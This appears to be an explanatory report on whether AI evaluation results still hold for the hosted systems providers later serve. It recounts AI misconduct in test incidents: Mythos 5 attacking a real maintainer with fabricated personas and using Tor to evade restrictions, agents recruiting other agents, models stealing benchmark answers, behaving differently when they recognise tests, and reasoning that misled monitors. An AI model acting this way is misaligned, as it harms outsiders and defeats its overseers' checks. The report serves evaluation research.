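# What an Auditor Must Trust for an AI Evaluation to Hold at Deployment

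## What an evaluation claims, and what it means to trust a component

An AI evaluation is a structured test of how an AI system behaves, such as how often it helps with a request to build a weapon or how well it finds flaws in software. Both developers and outside auditors run these tests. Regulators, business customers and researchers treat the results as evidence about the system people use. Most leading models run in a data centre, and users reach them over the internet. The provider, the company that serves the model, can change the system at any time without changing anything on the user's side. An auditor's result describes what the auditor tested on one occasion, so its value depends on how well it applies to what the provider serves afterwards.

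### How a hosted model answers a request

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. The serving stack, the software and hardware that turn a request into an answer, loads the weights into memory and runs them. When a user sends a message, the stack places the provider's system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions the user normally never sees. The stack splits the combined text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Settings such as "temperature" control how often it picks a less likely token. If the provider has given the model tools, such as web search, some of the output consists of commands, which the stack carries out before feeding the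 results back in. A safety filter, which is a separate program or model, checks the request or the answer and may block it, rewrite it or send the request to another model before the user sees a response.

Everything in that sequence that shapes behaviour belongs to the system's configuration. Two configurations can share all their weights and still behave very differently. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and requests aimed at copying the model's abilities into a competing model. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests, which Anthropic says happens in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of cyberdefenders and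 infrastructure companies. In Anthropic's own tests, which included no attempts to evade the filters, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks. That result holds for Fable 5 with its filters, but it would be badly wrong for Mythos 5.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) expresses the general point as a function, B = f(M, S, C). B is the behaviour users encounter, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around them (prompt, memory, document retrieval, interface, tools), and C is the context (who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees it). Testing M alone is enough to determine B only if S and C stay fixed or make no difference. In the paper's example of a medical adviser, one deployment returns the model's first answer to a question, while another with identical weights makes the model ask about history,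 medication and allergies before it recommends anything.

The system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) can greatly change an evaluation's result. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a preliminary result from OpenAI on how readily a model breaks into computers outside its assigned task. The measured tendency could be more than 100 times lower with the production system prompt and harness than in the research set-up. This figure comes from the developer and from a single evaluation, so it doesn't establish how much research and production results differ in general, but it does show that the system prompt and harness are too important to treat as details.

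The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. An auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests to a provider's system. Without its filter, the model complies with 100 of them. The filter stops 90 of those answers, so the evaluated system complies with 10 requests, and the auditor reports a compliance rate of 1%.

### Two statements in one

Readers of that report will conclude that the provider's system complies with about 1% of such requests. This conclusion combines two assertions. The first is that the evaluated configuration had a property P, here a compliance rate of 1%. The second is that the served configuration, the one that answers a given user's request, is the same as the evaluated one or equivalent to it in whatever matters for P. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call the first assertion substantive and the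 second referential. The 1,000 test requests are evidence only for the first. Testing ten thousand more on the same afternoon would make the 1% estimate more precise but would provide no evidence about which configuration users get the following month.

The same split appears in older standards for computer security. In its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the US Department of Defense (1985) set out how to rate the security of commercial computer products and warned that a rating did not approve a product for use at any particular site. Approval required a separate examination of the system in its place of use. For AI models, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties in verifying an evaluation: making sure that the test covers the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having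 tests that measure what they should. An auditor with perfect tests would still have to solve the first two.

"Equivalent in what matters for P" is the vaguest part of the conclusion, but an auditor cannot do without it. Nobody would repeat an audit because a provider replaced a dead server with an identical one, though a new threshold in the safety filter might require one. Ristea and Mavroudis count as part of the configuration any component that may materially affect the evaluated behaviour, down to hardware and routing, but applying this definition depends on what counts as material. Regulation has the same problem. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that governance frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining when a provider must disclose one or test again.

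### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define the referential half precisely. Let *i* be an identifier, such as a public model name. A resolution *r* maps the identifier to a configuration; for a hosted model, *r* is the provider's system for routing requests. Let *C* be the context in which people intend to use the claim: a period, a set of countries, a population of users. The resolution is stable for *i* over *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every observation *c* in *C*. A claim about the system named *i* is bound if the resolution is stable and yields a configuration, and unbound otherwise.

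Suppose the auditor in the invented example tested "Model X" on 1 March, for a report meant to cover all users for a year. On 1 April the provider installs a new filter and keeps the name. The result of 1% is still correct for the March configuration, but a customer who reads the report in May and sends requests to "Model X" reaches a different system. The claim is unbound because the name no longer identifies the system that the auditor tested, and this is true whether the new filter made the served system safer or more dangerous.

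Under this definition, claims about a system are bound if the provider never changes anything, even if outsiders have no way to tell. That is not enough for an auditor, who needs a binding, meaning a link between the result and the configuration that someone other than the provider can check. Abraham and Bucknall looked for such links in the public documents and interfaces of nine companies that serve their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the served system was the one in the safety documents. Their survey covers only what is visible from outside, so it shows that evidence is missing but gives little indication of how often the served systems differed from the documented ones.

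Ordinary software has had such links for decades. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Repeating the calculation on the same file gives the same string, while changing even one bit gives a different one in practice. With a good hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash. Including a program's hash in an audit therefore identifies exactly which program was audited.

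A digital signature also links a file to the key that signed it. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed this file and that the file has not been altered. A valid signature does not show that the file's contents are true, and a thief who copies the private key can produce signatures that are just as valid. Hashes and signatures also cover only the data they were computed from. A hash of the weights does not cover the system prompt or the filter, and the provider assembles the full configuration only when a request arrives.

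### Trusted and trustworthy

*What Is Security Engineering?* (Anderson, 2020), the opening chapter of a standard textbook, follows the US National Security Agency in defining a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. For example, an agency employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat was trusted but not trustworthy. In this usage, "trusted" describes exposure to a component's failure, whereas in everyday speech it is praise. For an auditor, a trusted component is one whose undetected failure could make the conclusion false. The safety filter in the invented example is trusted in this sense, whether or not anybody has examined it, because the 1% figure depends on it.

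The trusted computing base for a stated claim is its full set of trusted components. The term comes from American military computing. Around 1970, the armed services wanted to keep classified files on machines that people without clearance also used. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that an expert panel proposed in 1972 to route every access to data through one mechanism that would protect itself and be small enough to analyze completely. Nibaldi's 1979 report for the research corporation MITRE, *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, gave the name to all of an operating system's access controls together. The Defense Department's criteria, known as the Orange Book from 1983 on, brought the term into general use and widened it to cover every protection mechanism in a computer system, whether in hardware, firmware or software.

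The Department of Defense wanted the base inside the boundary to be as simple as its job allowed, and built so that nobody had to trust the parts outside it. It required a new evaluation after any change that could affect the protection mechanisms. It also conceded that even a flawless base depends on administrators correctly entering settings such as a user's clearance.

This scheme does not fit hosted AI well. The Orange Book dealt with whether a given user may read a given file, a yes-or-no question whose answer a small mechanism can enforce. A compliance rate depends on the whole configuration, and no small part of the system enforces it. It is still useful to ask which components a particular claim depends on. "The bare model complies with 10%" depends on the weights, their numerical format and the software that runs them. "The served system complies with 1%" depends on all of those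 plus the system prompt, the filter, the routing and the staff who can alter them. The first claim requires trust in fewer components but gives a user less information.

Auditors also tend to define the system too narrowly. Anderson lists six meanings of "system", from a single component up to the whole with its staff, managers and customers, and says vendors and evaluators mostly mean the narrowest. Products certified under that definition broke when someone ran a particular application or used the equipment in a way its designers had not foreseen. Lipner writes that by the late 1990s it was evident that products evaluated under the Orange Book resisted attack no better than others.

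### Checking moves trust to the checker

Inspecting a component is not always enough to justify trusting it, as Thompson (1984) showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. The C compiler on Unix was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to build each new version.

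Thompson first altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a back door that accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new copy. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler and deleted the alterations from the source. Every compiler built with the installed one still carried both alterations, but an inspector who read the source code of both programs would find no trace of them.

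Reading the source code had replaced trust in the login program with trust in the compiler. The same shift happens with each check on an AI system. An auditor who compares hashes of the weights relies on the program that computed them, and on the provider to load that same file when serving users. Secure hardware can report which software it has loaded, but the report can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. Scher and Thiergart raise this problem for chips that would report their own location, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

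Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. Taken literally, that would rule out every audit. In practice, a check is worth making when the checker is simpler than the thing it checks, open to inspection by more people, or inaccessible to the party with a motive to cheat. A second checker with a separate origin also helps, because an attacker then has to corrupt both in matching ways. A PhD dissertation, cited in a note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture, describes a remedy for Thompson's own attack.

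### Accident, routine change and deliberate substitution

Security engineering, Anderson's field, plans for "malice, error, or mischance". Hosted AI systems also undergo ordinary maintenance, which may do more than any of these to make the deployed system differ from the one evaluated.

The difference can be accidental. For example, an engineer might mistype a setting and switch the filter off in one region, or a fault in conversion might damage the weights. The provider may then sincerely tell the auditor that nothing has changed.

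In a routine change, the provider alters the system deliberately but without considering the audit. Ristea and Mavroudis treat this as the baseline case, and they include trials and regional versions that give different users different configurations at the same time. In April 2025, users found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the shift to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, and reversed it within four days. The name GPT-4o did not change, and researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

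In deliberate substitution, someone changes the configuration and wants others to believe it is the old one. A company that hosts another developer's model might quietly run a cheaper, compressed copy. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler variant, where the provider tunes a new configuration to answer the auditor's likely test questions just as the old one did. They class this separately because the provider still regards the new configuration as the same system, but the auditor faces the same deception.

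The invented system could lose its filter in all three ways. A typing error could disable it, a redesign to speed up responses could remove it, or the provider could run it only for the auditor's account. An honest change log would show the redesign, but it wouldn't show the typing error until somebody noticed it, and it wouldn't protect against a provider that filters selectively. Repeating the 1,000 requests from the auditor's account might detect the typing error or the redesign, but it wouldn't detect selective filtering.

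### The chain from test to user

The table covers the chain from the test to the user, then the tools for checking that chain. The auditor makes an assumption at each handoff, where a model, result or record passes to the next component or party. The middle column shows the usual arrangement for control, which varies between deployments.

| Link | Who controls it | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|
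| Model supplied for the test | Developer or provider | It is the model that the provider will release |
| Test environment and graders | Auditor, often on the provider's machines | The tests run as designed and the graders count correctly |
| Model name, version number or hash | Provider | It leads back to the evaluated configuration |
| Weight conversion and numerical format | Provider or outside host | Conversion leaves P intact |
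| Inference software and hardware | Provider, cloud company, chip maker | They run the same weights with the same settings |
| System prompt and tools | Provider, and businesses that build on the model | They match those in the test, or differ in ways that do not affect P |
| Safety filter and routing | Provider | The filter sees every request at the tested threshold, and the tested model answers |
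| Secure hardware that reports what it has loaded | Chip maker and data-centre operator | The report is true and covers everything that affects P |
| Signing keys | Chip maker, provider and their staff | Only the rightful holders can use them |
| Logs | Provider, or an independent log operator | They are complete and nobody has altered them |
| Decision to test again | Usually the provider | Someone notices the changes that matter and acts on them |

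## The evaluation run: the model supplied, the test environment and the graders

The chain starts before release, when the provider gives the auditor access to a model. The provider may supply a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, which the auditor runs on its own machines. Or it may supply an endpoint, an internet address that accepts requests and returns answers while the weights stay with the provider. The auditor's test software then sends tasks to the model. When a task calls for actions, such as running a program or scanning a network, those actions run in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be isolated from other systems. Graders score the results, and the auditor writes a report.

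An auditor who holds the checkpoint can hash it to identify which file was tested, but must trust the provider to give users the same file. An auditor who has only an endpoint must also trust the provider about which weights produced the answers, which system prompt the stack added, whether the filter was on and whether the auditor's account gets the same treatment as a customer's.

### Which model the provider supplies

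LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417. It attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta offered for download that day. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

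Meta had partly disclosed the variant by including the word "Experimental" in its leaderboard name. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. The votes were real, and the score was a sound measurement of the variant. Only the referential half of the claim failed, because the variant was not a model that people could download.

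A provider can also mislead by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let a few companies test variants privately and withdraw scores they did not like. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The paper discloses that some of its authors work at Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard.

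The invented example from the previous section shows how much selection can matter. Suppose the provider submits 27 variants, each is tested separately on 1,000 requests, and every variant has a true compliance rate of 1%. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest of the 27 will be about 0.4% on average. If the provider publishes only that one, the published rate is less than half the true one, even though the test was run properly. An auditor can correct for this only by knowing how many variants the provider tried.

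Even without any selection, the tested checkpoint may differ from the released model because training continued after the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, often tests models before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases. One of the four was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so the finding applies to the released Opus 4.5 only if later changes did not affect this behaviour.

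Two tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suggest how far checkpoints can differ. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the first version took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial control systems. About a month later, a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the corporate network and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, according to UK AISI results quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the first difference, but it is a less likely explanation for the second because no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

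Developers collect their test results in system cards, the reports they publish alongside a model. If a card gives a hacking score from one snapshot and a refusal rate from another, each number can be correct even though no single configuration has both properties. The same problem arises when safeguards differ between tests. Anthropic explained in September 2026 that it had run Claude Opus 4.7 through cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with its released models. A score from such a run describes the model without those safeguards, so a reader should not combine it with a refusal rate from the released product. Developers can prevent this by naming the snapshot and the active safeguards next to each result.

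### Testing without the safeguards

Auditors often ask for a version of a model with fewer safeguards than users get, to find out the most it can do. In July 2026 UK AISI did this with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. In 10 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which UK AISI tested in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

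UK AISI stresses that the tested configurations are not commercially available. The public gets Fable 5 with its filters, so it does not encounter anything like the tested system. But organisations approved by Anthropic to use Mythos 5 might, because their version also lacks those filters, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out. The 9 in 43 result shows that the model they use can attack strangers and sometimes tries to do so unprompted. It is not an estimate of how often their agents would do this, because their tasks, prompts and monitoring probably differ from those in the test.

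A test without safeguards can still set an upper limit on what the protected system does. In the invented example, the bare model complies with 10% of harmful requests. If the filter can only remove answers, it cannot add harmful ones, so users would receive harmful answers to at most 10% of the same requests. Such a limit is most useful when it is low. If the bare model had complied with only 0.1%, the auditor would not need to rely on the filter, because the conclusion would hold even if the filter failed completely. A limit of 10% is still valid, but it is far above the 1% that customers actually face and does not show whether the filter works.

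The limit does not hold if a safeguard does more than remove answers. Fable 5 sends flagged requests to a different model, which a test of the first model does not cover. Blocking one of an agent's actions may also lead it to try another. During the July test, Mythos 5 used the anonymity network Tor to get around some network restrictions on GitHub, the site hosting the software project. A developer can also create an unprotected variant by retraining the model not to refuse, but this changes the weights and may weaken other skills. If it does, the variant's failures would be weaker evidence about the original.

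The upper limit an auditor finds on a model's ability also depends on how hard the auditor tried. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt and found that its performance was still improving at that point, so its initial failure on Cooling Tower did not show the limit of its ability. Its successes may overstate the danger to well-protected companies, since the simulated networks had no active defenders, as The Decoder notes.

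### What the sandbox contributes to the result

The sandbox usually belongs to the auditor or a contractor, and its faults can spoil a result even if the provider has been fully open. In its September 2026 review, Anthropic described four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that one outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

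Such faults can harm outsiders and change what the test measures. A model with unintended internet access might look up a solution, so its score would no longer reflect unaided skill. In UK AISI's test, a configuration error in some task prompts led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. That may partly explain its misconduct in those runs, although UK AISI saw similar behaviour when the instructions were correct.

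UK AISI's runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents to cooperate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The usual margin-of-error formula assumes independent trials, so applying it to the 9 misbehaving runs out of 43 may make the rate look more precise than it is.

### When a model recognises a test

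A result may not apply to users even if the sandbox works and the provider serves exactly the weights the auditor tested. The model may detect signs of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A matching hash cannot rule this out, since the same file produces both kinds of behaviour. The auditor therefore has to trust that the model will behave the same way when it detects no signs of a test.

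A simple calculation shows when this matters. Let *a* be the share of test tasks that the model recognises as tests, and *b* the share of ordinary tasks that it mistakes for tests. Let *p* be its rate of harmful behaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and *q* its rate when it does not. If the tasks are otherwise alike:

rate in the test = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

rate in deployment = *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*

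deployment rate minus test rate = (*a* − *b*)(*q* − *p*)

The difference is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion has no effect on its behaviour. Suppose instead that the model in the invented example recognises 80% of the auditor's requests and refuses them all, complies with 5% of the rest, and never mistakes a real user for an auditor. The auditor measures a compliance rate of 1%, but the rate for users is 5%, with the same weights, prompt and filter.

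After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, ran the simulations, so no action reached the real internet. The researchers measured misconduct by counting how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They measured awareness by searching the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task, for statements that the results of its actions were fabricated.

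| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Awareness can bias such results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more readily than it would in reality, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may hold back, which would make its measured rate too low. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, but the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not determine whether the fall from 60% to almost nothing came from better alignment or greater awareness.

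Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. One problem it found in Mythos 5 was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, this tendency decreased on an evaluation kept out of the training. UK AISI could not run such an experiment because it does not control the training. However, a model might also recognise this evaluation as a test, so the result supports Anthropic's explanation without ruling out the other explanation.

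Anthropic's own simulations also produced much higher rates for the newer models. In a hacking exercise that the model could not solve within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. UK AISI had measured 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two evaluations used different tasks and counted different actions as harmful, so their results do not contradict each other. But they simulated similar misconduct and their rates for Opus 5 still differed by a factor of about thirty, so neither rate can serve as a general estimate of how it behaves in deployment.

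One defence of a model that misbehaves in a simulation is that it knew nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this defence by recreating the July incident. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

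In July, Anthropic said that in the earlier incidents its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It revised this view in September, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

These experiments also took place in simulations and rely on the models' own statements, which may be incomplete or wrong. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the 100 challenges were for, it said 45% of the time that they were at least partly a test of alignment, although it had raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The text a model writes while working may therefore show only part of what it can recognise. UK AISI had the full chains of thought, but an auditor who receives only summaries would also have to trust the provider not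 to omit anything important.

UK AISI recommends treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. An attack in a test still shows that the model will attack under some conditions. There is more reason to discount good behaviour when the model has recognised the test, because that behaviour is little evidence of what the model does at other times.

### Errors by graders

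Small error rates in grading can greatly distort a result when the behaviour is rare. If *r* is the true rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then:

reported rate = *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)

In the invented example, 10 of the 1,000 answers are harmful. A grader that catches 80% of them finds 8. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 990 harmless answers, it adds about 10 more, and the auditor reports 1.8% instead of 1%. The wrongly flagged answers account for the whole excess. An auditor who knows *s* and *f* can solve the equation for *r*, but estimating them requires people to check a sample of answers. A random sample of 100 would contain about one harmful answer, far too few to estimate *s*. The auditor would have to check many more or add answers already known to be harmful.

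This correction assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on every system. A capable model can undermine that assumption by influencing the grader. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read chains of thought on its incidents. They caught all of them except the Mythos 5 attack, where the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Filters and monitors that block actions as they happen did better. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have stopped the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A grader that sees only actions and their effects is harder to influence through reasoning, though it may miss intentions that the chain of thought reveals.

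Human graders also have biases. LMArena's voters judged long, heavily formatted answers from the experimental version of Maverick, and part of its score may reflect a preference for that style.

The source of an automated grader matters too. UK AISI used Opus 5 to run simulations that tested Opus 5 and other Anthropic models. Nothing suggests that this skewed the results, but an auditor who uses a provider's model to test the provider's products has to trust that company for both the product and the test. Repeating a sample of the tests with another developer's model would show whether the choice of model affects the results.

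### Keeping the questions secret

A test of skill is useful only if the model has not been trained on its questions. When an auditor tests a model through an endpoint, every question passes through the provider's machines, so the auditor has to trust the provider not to keep the questions or train on them. Running the test inside secure hardware could reduce the need for this trust.

LMArena shows how much a model's score can rise when it is trained on questions like those in the test. Companies with models on LMArena receive many of the users' questions, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions from the same source, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Part of this gain may be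 real improvement at answering the kinds of questions people ask, but a customer with different questions should not expect a gain of that size.

Models can also obtain answers during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the campaign lasted more than four days. A score obtained with stolen answers does not measure the intended skill, though the theft is evidence of considerable hacking ability.

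### The auditor's competence and independence

UK AISI's account shows that even an experienced, well-resourced auditor can make serious mistakes. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs with purpose-built tools, and general security monitoring picked up the Tor traffic on 28 July, three days after the misconduct began. Readers of an audit cannot easily detect such weaknesses, so they have to trust the auditor's skill as well as the provider's honesty.

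Anyone relying on an audit also has to trust that the auditor could report freely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) says that when developers grant access to non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A developer could therefore leave a weak area out of the audit or delay an unwelcome finding, even if every published number is correct. The paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company has selected.

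Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much an auditor takes on the company's word. The first corresponds to the best current practice and still relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

A second outside reviewer can catch some of what the first party missed. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the incidents in the partner's environment. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set, and the fourth incident in it, because it was assembling transcripts for METR, which had not yet reached any conclusions.

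## Model names, version numbers and hashes

Auditors and customers access a hosted model through an API and specify a model name in each request. Auditors usually repeat that name in their reports to show which system they tested. The name identifies that system only to the extent that the provider limits what it serves under the name.

Programmers have a similar problem with source code. Ristea and Mavroudis compare three kinds of reference in Git, the most widely used system for tracking versions of code. A branch name such as "main" moves to each new version. A tag by convention stays on one version, such as a release, but people with access can move or delete it. Git computes a commit hash from the content, so the same hash cannot later refer to different code.

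Identifiers for AI models follow the same pattern. An alias can be redirected to a different model, like a Git branch that moves to a new commit. A snapshot name, like a Git tag, keeps referring to the same model only if the provider keeps its promise not to change it. A content hash is computed from the model's files, so it identifies them without relying on a promise, but it covers only those files. A family name such as "GPT-5" refers to a product line and doesn't identify a particular model.

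| Identifier | What stays fixed | Who can break the link to the tested system |
|---|---|---|
| Family name | The brand | The provider, with any release |
| Alias | Nothing beyond the provider's policy for choosing a snapshot | The provider, whenever it moves the alias |
| Snapshot name | Usually the weights, by promise | Provider or host staff who replace the weights or change the software and filters around them |
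| Content hash | Every bit of the hashed files | Whoever loads a different file, or changes a component outside the hash |

### Names that move

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. An audit of "deepseek-chat" with no test date could apply to any of them. A date would narrow the possibilities, because DeepSeek's public release notes give the date of each change, but the reader would have to trust that the notes are complete.

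Aliases let customers receive model improvements without changing their own programs. For its older models, Anthropic moves an alias to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of that snapshot's release. An auditor who has to use an alias can at least record which snapshot it pointed to on the day of the test. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a lookup that takes an alias and returns the model's full identifier. The answer still comes from the provider, but it is a specific claim that later evidence could contradict.

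Sometimes a model is available only under a name that the company can reassign to a newer model. OpenAI offers the model behind its ChatGPT app to developers as chat-latest. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and its earlier entries, the company released that name in May 2026 and had pointed it to a new model five times by the end of November. OpenAI recommends other models for business use. An auditor who wants to know what ChatGPT users get therefore has to test under a name whose underlying model changes every month or two.

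The clearest case of a model's weights changing under the same name is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users for up to four days. Suppose a researcher had measured how often GPT-4o contradicts users, and a colleague had repeated the test a week later, during those four days, and got a different result. The first result could have been wrong, the two methods could have differed, or the model could have changed, and the colleague could not have told which from the name. Regular retesting might also have missed the change. An auditor who repeated the test on one random day each month would have had about a 13% chance of hitting the four days, and tests before and after them would have agreed.

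Regulators face the same difficulty when they try to confirm a repair. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, xAI's model, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. Without those two facts, nobody outside xAI can test the faulty version against the repaired one.

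When a model's weights change, the earlier result is weak evidence about the new model. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICML 2026) argues from theory and experiments that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update. *The Moving Target* (2026) recommends, based on repeated measurements of successive models, that developers date each trust score, tie it to one checkpoint, and measure again for the next. Following this recommendation takes little effort, but the measurements did not cover closed APIs or larger models, so they don't show how quickly scores for the leading commercial systems go out of date.

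### What a snapshot name leaves open

A user often cannot tell a snapshot from an alias by its name. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the company dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation and that each new identifier refers to one fixed model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent, but the only snapshot it lists is gpt-6-astra, which has no date either. An auditor who sees such a name has to look up the provider's policy, and should keep a copy because the policy can change.

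The promise also covers less than an auditor might expect. Anthropic states that it does not update the "weights or configuration" of an existing identifier, but it also says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token, can change, and that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. For the purposes of an audit, all three are part of the configuration.

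If the provider in the invented example made the same promise about Model X and kept it, the bare model's 10% compliance rate would still describe the snapshot, as long as the software running it stayed equivalent. The 1% rate measured with the filter might no longer hold, because the provider could replace the filter without changing the name.

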